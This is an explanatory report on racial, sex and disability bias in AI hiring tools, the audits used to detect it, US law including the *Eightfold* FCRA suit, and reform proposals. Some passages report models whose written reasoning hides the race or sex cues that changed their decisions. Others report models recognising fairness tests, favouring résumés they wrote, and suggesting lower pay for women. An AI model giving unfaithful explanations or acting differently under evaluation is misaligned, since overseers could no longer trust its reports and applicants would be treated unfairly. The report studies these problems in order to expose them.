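| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. The largest gap in the other direction was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gap by sex was 5.80 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku.

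Pairing makes small gaps easier to detect, because only the pairs with different answers matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. If $b$ and $c$ are those two counts, the test is approximately:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This gives a $z$ of about 13.7. If half of all applicants advanced, the ordinary comparison of two selection rates would give only about 4.6 for the same gap and number of applications.

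Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, perhaps caused by the training developers use to correct bias. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was their only model from 2023, and other researchers got different results from it. An and his colleagues found that it favoured women, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minority applicants. The studies asked different questions and may have used different versions of the model. The evidence that later models rarely penalise Black or female names in this kind of test is therefore stronger than the evidence that all earlier models did.

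Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose their main test before collecting data, then made 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

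That is good evidence against a large gap in the conditions they tested. However, they used only 12 basic résumés for hiring, kept the prompts short and signaled race or sex only through names.

### Bias that returned with realistic prompts

Tests with short prompts may miss a problem that appears in ordinary use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that instructions not to discriminate brought gaps close to zero in simple tests. They then kept those instructions and added the employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page.

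When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps were as large as 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

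When the researchers deleted the praise of diversity taken from Meta's careers page, the gaps remained about the same size, so that language does not appear to explain them. The researchers could not predict which combination of details would produce a gap, so an employer would have to test the exact prompt it planned to use.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who checked it for bias would have found only plausible comments about qualifications.

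The researchers also took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured résumés that listed the historically Black colleges, which included Morehouse, where Derek Mobley studied. That is the opposite of the bias he alleges, but the experiment did not test Workday's software.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. They found patterns in its internal calculations that corresponded to race and sex, and set them to a neutral value. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability in most of the models. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial chatbot does not have.

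### Why the results conflict

Whether a model favours men or women can depend on what it is asked. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899. A model could therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and then suggest paying them less than men.

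Names did not cause all of that difference. The women's versions also contained words such as "empathetic", while the men's contained words such as "decisive". A separate test used the same descriptions for both sexes. Men's names, titles and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Names are an imperfect signal of group membership. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make decisions, warns that names can also suggest social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues used over 14.8 million prompts to show that different signals of the same group can change both the size and the direction of a measured bias.

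The wording of the job advert also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. A tool may therefore show one bias when its vendor tests it with one advert and the opposite bias when a customer uses another.

When a language model ranks applicants, the order in which they are listed can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first in the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places, at least about as much as any effect of race they measured. An employer that submits applications alphabetically could therefore favor ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet. It could avoid this by shuffling the list several times and averaging the rankings.

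Rankings can also be unstable without favouring any group. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then switched them all to a different name. In pools of 50, the top candidate changed in 45.5% of trials. The change was arbitrary, since no candidate had a more favourable name than the others.

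Finally, models may recognise that someone is testing them. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one résumé under four names, the models always ranked the candidates equally. When asked later what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the candidates' qualifications varied, they volunteered this only 2% of the time. The equal rankings do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, since the models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed. But a vendor that relied on such comparisons would learn almost nothing about how its tool ranks real applicants.

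*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of ten recent open-weight models, found that the models' biases were correlated, which made some groups more likely than others to be rejected by every model. Conflicting results across studies therefore do not mean that errors average out across employers.

### Recruiters who follow the tool

Employers often argue that a recruiter, not the software, makes the decision. Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection a human decision-maker provides by asking 528 people to choose candidates for interviews. In each task, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified and had similar work histories; two of them were White and two belonged to one other racial group. The fifth was unqualified.

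Without recommendations, people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they picked mostly White candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% when simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-White ones. When the recommendations had a milder bias, modelled on real software, people's choices closely matched them. The recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor.

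The experiment probably overstates how often professional recruiters would follow bad advice. The participants were online volunteers, mostly with little hiring experience, and they lost nothing by following the recommendation when the candidates were equally good. But recruiters often choose between similar applicants under time pressure, and a small bias in the recommendations could matter most then.

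Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for human involvement do not solve this problem. Its result also weakens the case for letting New York City employers skip an audit when recruiters play the main role. Comparing recruiters' decisions with and without the recommendations would be better evidence of their independence than a policy giving them the final word.

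*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the employer. This does not show that the managers corrected any mistakes.

### AI as the interviewer

The best evidence of benefits comes from an experiment in which AI conducted some of the interviews, but human recruiters evaluated all of them and made the hiring decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

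Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and those hired were no less productive. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) also quotes an earlier version of their paper: 18% more applicants started work, and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Recruiters had not predicted these improvements. The AI interviews were also more consistent and associated with more information relevant to hiring.

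eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI.

These results support using AI to collect information, but not necessarily to score it. They are averages, so they do not show whether the gap between any two groups grew or shrank. A more consistent interview could reduce the influence of a biased interviewer, but speech recognition that works poorly for some accents could create a new gap.

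Requiring an AI interview can also change who remains in the process. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. About a quarter also finished in a second experiment, where the interview took 30 to 40 minutes. An employer's impact ratio could therefore depend heavily on whether the employer counted the people who dropped out.

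### Models that prefer their own writing

A model that screens résumés may also prefer those it wrote itself. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite each of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then asked the models to compare the versions. After controlling for quality, they found that the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own versions over the human ones.

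Preferences between different models' writing were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own résumés to those written by Llama 3.3-70B, while GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own to other models'. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

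An applicant's choice of chatbot is not a protected trait, so this preference is not in itself disparate treatment under Title VII. It could produce a disparate impact if one protected group used the favoured model more than another. Suppose a tool shortlists 32% of applicants who used its model and 20% of those who wrote their own résumés. If 60% of applicants under 40 and 30% of older applicants used the model, the tool would shortlist 27.2% of the younger group and 23.6% of the older group, an impact ratio of 0.87.

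That ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule, although the tool gave some applicants a large advantage for a reason unrelated to the job. A claimant with enough data might still challenge the tool. But if both groups used the model equally, the ratio would be 1.0 and discrimination law would probably offer the rejected applicants no remedy.

The models' preference for AI-written résumés over human ones can cause employers to miss good candidates, so employers have other reasons to fix it. Xu and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore who or what had written a résumé. They also tried combining the screening model's vote with those of smaller models. These measures reduced the preference by 17% to 63% across the models they tested.

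### Which claims the evidence supports

A counterfactual gap points toward disparate treatment because the applications differ only in a signal of race or sex. Evidence that the scores predict performance would therefore not excuse the gap. But the claimant would have to prove intent, which is difficult if the employer told the model to ignore race and sex. The claim would be stronger if the employer had seen the gap in its own tests and kept using the tool.

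In many of the recent experiments, the applicants with a discrimination claim would be White or male, and Title VII protects them too. The EEOC has retreated from disparate impact, but it can still pursue intentional discrimination against them. Federal law therefore still gives vendors a reason to test their models for biases such as a three-point advantage for Black names.

The gaps that Gaebler and colleagues found among real applicants fit disparate impact better than disparate treatment, so an employer could not rebut a disparate impact claim by showing that swapping names made little difference.

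An annual audit could miss many of the gaps in these experiments. If a model advances 50% of Black applicants and 47% of equally qualified White applicants, the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A gap of 12 percentage points can also pass if the rates are 80% and 68%, which give a ratio of 0.85, but the same gap fails at 30% and 18%, where the ratio is 0.60. New York's audit also doesn't cover salary estimates, and if an employer rewrites a prompt in March, the new version may not be examined until the next audit in January.

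An employer could run a counterfactual test with its own prompt and old applications before using the tool. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or prompt, and separately measure selection rates among real applicants. New York's allowance for test data makes these two kinds of evidence easy to confuse. If an auditor submitted identical résumés under men's and women's names, the work-history filter would get a perfect ratio of 1.0, although it advances only 30 women for every 50 men in the real applicant pool.

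## What comparisons between groups leave out

A counterfactual test can show that a tool treats similar applicants differently, and an impact ratio can show that it passes one group more often than another. These comparisons work best when a large employer uses one stable product to rank everyone who applies. They show much less when a tool is equally arbitrary toward every group, keeps no usable records, or screens out only a few disabled applicants.

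### The case for relying on existing law

Title VII covers an employer's results as well as its motives, so an applicant can challenge a model without understanding how it works. Any tool that advances some people and rejects others produces selection rates, which anyone with the records can compare across groups. An employer that finds a gap early can usually fix it cheaply, so the prospect of liability gives employers a reason to test. On this view, legislators do not have to anticipate each new technology, because the statute that covered Duke Power's paper tests in 1971 also covers a language model now.

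Burrows, the former EEOC chair, defended much of this argument in September 2026. She wrote that the ban on unjustified impact is one of the few legal incentives to make sure hiring software works as advertised. She argued that employers benefit too, because AI systems can produce convincing results from irrelevant data.

Burrows calls existing law "not a complete answer" to discriminatory or badly designed AI, but wants to preserve it while Congress works out new laws.

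### When a biased model predicts well

An older objection, from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), is that Title VII may excuse the discrimination that machine learning tends to produce. An employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and machine learning finds whatever predicts the outcome in the data. If supervisors have long underrated women, a model trained on their ratings will score women lower, and the scores will seem accurate when checked against the same ratings.

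In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim warned courts against mechanically applying the usual steps of a disparate-impact case to data-driven hiring models. A model may rely on a correlation that comes from inaccurate or unrepresentative data and has nothing to do with why someone is good at a job. Kim read Title VII's ban on classifying workers in ways that limit their opportunities as a direct ban on biased scoring systems. She wanted employers to show that their data and models were sound, not just that the scores correlated with something.

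The business necessity defence has turned out to be harder for employers to prove than Barocas and Selbst feared. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court rejected a study that relied on vague supervisor rankings, and many vendors have published no evidence that their scores predict job performance. Plaintiffs can also reply by citing model multiplicity, because an equally accurate model with less disparate impact may exist.

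Both replies depend on courts continuing to demand real evidence. If courts adopted the OLC opinion's standard, under which a plausible connection to the job is enough, almost any model with a modest correlation would be safe. Barocas and Selbst predicted something close to this.

### Rejections that fall evenly

A résumé parser that cannot read two-column layouts might reject the 10% of applicants who use them. If every group uses such layouts equally often, the parser does not lower any group's impact ratio, and swapping names on the résumés does not change the results. The rejected applicants have no discrimination claim, because American employers may generally turn people away for a bad reason as long as it is not a prohibited one.

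Employers have only a weak commercial reason to fix the parser when applicants are plentiful. If 2,400 people apply for a few openings and 300 would do the job well, the parser makes the employer miss about 30 of them, but the employer still has 270 and will probably never notice. The 30 people lose their chance at the job, and if other employers use the same parser, they lose their chance at those jobs too.

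### One model for ten employers

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many employers rely on the same or similar software. In this example, 500 men and 500 women apply to the same ten employers, and each employer advances 20% of the applicants.

| | One shared model | Ten unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| People each employer advances | 200 | 200 |
| Impact ratio, if men and women pass equally | 1.0 | 1.0 |
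| Average number of employers that advance each person | 2 | 2 |
| People whom all ten employers reject | 800 | About 107 |

If ten employers screen the same applicants with unrelated models and each rejects 80% of them, an applicant has about a 10.7% chance (0.8^10) of being rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model and cutoff, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so the chance is 80%. Comparing men with women would not distinguish the two situations.

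Real software falls between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It reused each applicant's results for any other pymetrics application in the next 330 days.

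Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected for all ten. The models turned down about 42% of applicants for the average position, so if ten such decisions were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten. People who send ten applications may choose more selective jobs, but even using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce.

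The excess shows that the models agreed with one another, but their shared rejections may have been correct. Ten careful recruiters would also agree to reject someone who lacked the necessary skills, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, but those résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones.

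A simulation provides better evidence that the rejected applicants were not simply unemployable. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But if they had applied only to positions linked by shared applicants to the ones they had actually applied for, they would have needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

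### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that counting rejections is misleading because the number of jobs is the same whether or not employers share a model. If the ten employers in the example have 100 openings between them, 900 of the 1,000 applicants will not be hired either way. When one employer hires the top candidates, the next hires from further down the list.

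Hedden and Raghavan give an example with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same random ranking, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own, the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance is one in three either way. They also find no general reason to expect a shared model to exclude a whole racial group more often than separate models would. A shared model might make bias easier to detect, because investigators could trace the outcomes to a single ranking.

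This answers the claim that monoculture creates unemployment well, but it depends on employers working down a full ranking until they fill every job. Many tools instead divide applicants at a fixed score, as pymetrics did, and an employer with thousands of applicants rarely needs to go back to those below it. Somebody else gets the job, but that does little for a person whom the shared model has misjudged ten times.

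Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information. If every model wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, employers who share one model will all reject the same 20%. Ten fully independent models would all reject the same suitable applicant only about once in ten million cases, although real models are too similar to be that independent. A single model may also keep favouring familiar kinds of candidate, so employers learn little about the others. Combining several models into one score could preserve the benefits of variety, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether vendors could do this in practice.

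Discrimination law covers few of these problems. Bommasani and colleagues point out that agencies can investigate only patterns that follow a protected trait, and that the people whom every model rejects may have no such trait in common.

### Tools that leave poor records

Selection rates are easiest to calculate when software scores completed applications, but a tool that chooses whom to invite can exclude people before they apply. For example, a tool might search the records of 5,000 men and 5,000 women with similar qualifications, then invite 150 of the men and 90 of the women to apply for a job. A third of the invited men and a third of the invited women apply, and the employer interviews 20 of the 50 men and 12 of the 30 women. Among applicants, both selection rates are 40% and the impact ratio is 1.0. But the tool invited women at only 60% of the men's rate, and $z$ for that difference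 is about 3.9. Nobody can calculate the invitation rates unless the vendor recorded whom the tool passed over.

AI agents make the problem harder. An agent filling a job might search several websites, message promising candidates, answer their questions and negotiate their pay. It may have no fixed list of the people it considered, leaving no denominator for a selection rate. A claimant could ask the court to treat the whole search as one practice because its parts are inseparable, but she would still need evidence of whom the agent left out.

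The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which salary negotiations don't produce. If an AI agent negotiates average salaries of $72,000 with men and $70,000 with women for the same job, the ratio is 0.97. That looks harmless by the four-fifths standard, but across 500 women the difference is $1 million a year. Title VII covers pay, so it can apply to this gap, but an employer has to compare salaries to find it.

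When recruiters write their own prompts, company-wide selection rates can also hide gaps under individual prompts. Suppose ten recruiters each use a chatbot to screen 100 men and 100 women. With five of the prompts, the chatbot advances 50 men and 30 women, and with the other five it advances 30 men and 50 women. The company's overall rates for men and women are equal, although the gap under each prompt has a $z$ of about 2.9. If nobody saved the prompts, the company cannot work out which instructions caused the gaps.

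An annual figure can also hide the effect of an update. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men throughout the year, but 48% of women before an update in July and 35% afterwards. If the number of applicants stays steady, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83 for the year but 0.70 for the version now in use.

Overall averages at pymetrics hid gaps in individual positions, even though the company kept good records and tried to remove bias from every model. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of them, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those positions received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The true extent of adverse impact may be greater, since about 60% of applicants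 did not state their race.

Better record-keeping would help, since most of these weaknesses concern records rather than the legal standard. California already requires employers to keep the data that a system uses or produces, which should include prompts. A similar rule could require search tools to log everyone they consider. To test an agent that searches the open web, an employer could create a pool of fictional candidates and see whom the agent contacts.

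### Disability and the limits of averages

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 does not depend on comparing groups. It forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, such as offering a written interview to someone who stammers.

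The usual statistics are a poor guide to compliance. Suppose 1,000 people take an automated voice interview, including 100 with disabilities, ten of whom stammer. The software rejects all ten and passes half of everyone else. Disabled applicants then pass at 45% and the others at 50%. The ratio is 0.90, and the difference is not statistically significant ($z$ < 1). An audit would probably find no problem, even though the software rejected everyone who stammers.

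A separate figure for people who stammer would reveal the problem in this example, but most employers receive too few applications from them to calculate one reliably. Employers also generally cannot ask about disabilities before making a job offer. Even people with the same diagnosis may find different parts of an assessment difficult.

The EEOC explained in its 2022 guidance, since removed, that testing for race and sex bias does not show that a tool is fair to disabled people, because each disability is unique. One of its examples was a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in employment, including someone who stopped working for medical treatment. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the judge in *Mobley* allowed one applicant to make a similar argument, that Workday's tools treat employment gaps correlated with medical leave as a proxy for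 disability.

Monoculture, in which many employers use the same hiring algorithm, can also lead all of them to reject an applicant because of a disability. Hedden and Raghavan describe how one company after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. A comparison between large groups at any one company probably would not have revealed this.

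An employer can test for such barriers by asking disabled people to try the tool, then checking whether the features that cause trouble matter to the job. If slow speech lowers a score, for example, the employer should ask whether the work requires fast speech. The employer also needs to offer an alternative that applicants can use, but applicants can't ask for one if they don't know about the assessment.

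### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and the right to know

Liability encourages testing only if someone might sue, and an applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to suspect discrimination. State notice laws address this problem unevenly. Illinois requires employers to disclose their use of AI, but Epstein Becker Green reports that in June 2026 the state withdrew its proposed rules on what the notice must say. Those rules would have required employers to name the product and its developer.

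A lawsuit against the vendor Eightfold AI relies on a much older disclosure law. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, partly because secret and inaccurate files were costing people jobs. Although most people associate the Act with loans, it also covers reports on a person's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies for employment decisions. The complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc.* (2026) describes its main requirements:

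- Before obtaining a report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her permission.
- Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to correct it.
- The company that makes the report must use reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, and must investigate errors she disputes.

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for jobs at PayPal through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name, and she did not get an interview. She and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold scored applicants from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, using information the applicants had not put in their applications, and that it drew on online sources, other employers' data and its own inferences about applicants'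 personalities.

The suit complains about secrecy, and the law firm Jones Walker emphasises that it does not claim the algorithm was biased. The plaintiffs therefore don't need to present selection rates or prove that they belong to a disadvantaged group. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could claim between $10 million and $100 million without showing that anyone would have been hired.

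Eightfold disputes the claims and denies scraping social media, ERE reports. In April 2026 it moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). By then the case had moved from a California state court to federal court, where Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the central question as open.

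Whether the Act covers a vendor depends largely on where its program gets information. A program that only compares a résumé with a job posting resembles an employer's own filing system, while one that adds facts from elsewhere is more like a background-check company. In a 2024 document, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, suggested that even using other employers' data to generate scores could bring a vendor under the Act. That reading would cover many models that learn from several customers' data. The Bureau withdrew the document in May 2025, so the plaintiffs must persuade the court without its support.

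TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators rather than courts should settle the matter. The Act's definition is broad, however, even though Congress did not write it with learned scores in mind, and the complaint quotes a 1970 warning in Congress about people losing opportunities to a "stolid and unthinking machine". Courts have also applied Title VII, another old statute, to new products.

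If Kistler won, she could find out that a tool had scored her and correct a wrong job date, but the Act still would not require Eightfold to show that the score predicted performance. The Act would also probably not cover a recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot that adds no outside information about the applicants.

### What the main proposals would fix

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Main drawback |
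|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Gaps that appear after an update or a new prompt | False alarms, and little help for small employers |
| Testing before sale | Defects that affect every customer | Results may not match how a customer uses the tool |
| Access for outside researchers | People whom many employers reject | Risks to applicants' privacy |
| A duty to explain | Hidden tools and some arbitrary rejections | Explanations may be wrong |

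Continuous monitoring suits large employers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, the July update described above would produce a $z$ of nearly 7 within a month. With 40 of each, the difference would take two or three months to pass the usual threshold. Frequent checks flag more differences that are due to chance. A fair tool tested every month at the 5% level would trigger at least one false alarm in about 46% of years. ERE recommends tracking accuracy over several years as well, since a tool can stop predicting performance even if no gap opens between groups.

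Testing before sale puts the work on the company that can change the model, but that company cannot anticipate every prompt and cutoff an employer might use. The EU has chosen this approach. American states might face a legal obstacle to requiring it. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a draft federal bill that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate AI's use in employment. If the bill passed, a state that required tests before sale would have to show that its rule concerned use.

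Only an organization that can link one person's applications across employers can find repeated rejections. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. Pymetrics supplied their data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. They acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. That makes voluntary access unreliable in the long term, though any compulsory scheme would need strong protection for applicants' identities.

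A duty to explain would help the person with the two-column résumé, who could send it again in another format. But Karvonen and Marks found that a model's own account of its decision is weak evidence of what caused it. A better explanation would come from rerunning the application without the suspected feature, such as an employment gap, and reporting whether the score changed. Detailed explanations also help people game the score, and they have more to gain when many employers share it.

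Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and one of Bommasani's co-authors, proposes using chance to reduce repeated rejections. In the earlier example, each employer could have a recruiter read a random 5% (40 résumés) of the applications that the shared model rejected. Recruiters would then read at least one application from about 40% of the people whom the model would otherwise reject everywhere. If employers hired any of these low scorers, they would also gain performance data that validation studies usually lack.

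### Rules that could send employers back to recruiters

Every added duty gives employers a reason to abandon software, and the recruiters who replace it may be less fair. Suppose the impact ratio for women is 0.70 with recruiters and 0.85 with a tool, and a new testing rule raises the tool's ratio to 0.90. If the rule also causes more than a quarter of the employers using the tool to return to recruiters, the average ratio falls below 0.85 and women are worse off than before the rule.

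The evidence does not establish that software is generally fairer than people. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but also one in which recruiters who used recommendations discriminated more than those who worked alone. They also note that employers discriminated against distinctively Black names for 7% of positions in the experiment with invented applications, while 10.6% of pymetrics positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These figures measure different things, because the experiment varied names while the pymetrics data came from real applicants with different abilities.

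The risk of deterring good tools depends heavily on which screening methods a rule covers. New York City requires audits of software but not of recruiters, so an employer can avoid the audit by reading résumés by hand. Requiring employers to keep records and compare selection rates for every screening method, as the Uniform Guidelines already do, would remove that advantage of reading by hand. A requirement to test a shared model is less of a deterrent because the vendor can spread the cost across its customers. If a test costs $500,000 and the vendor has 1,000 customers, each pays $500, which is unlikely to persuade many of them to go back to reading every résumé.
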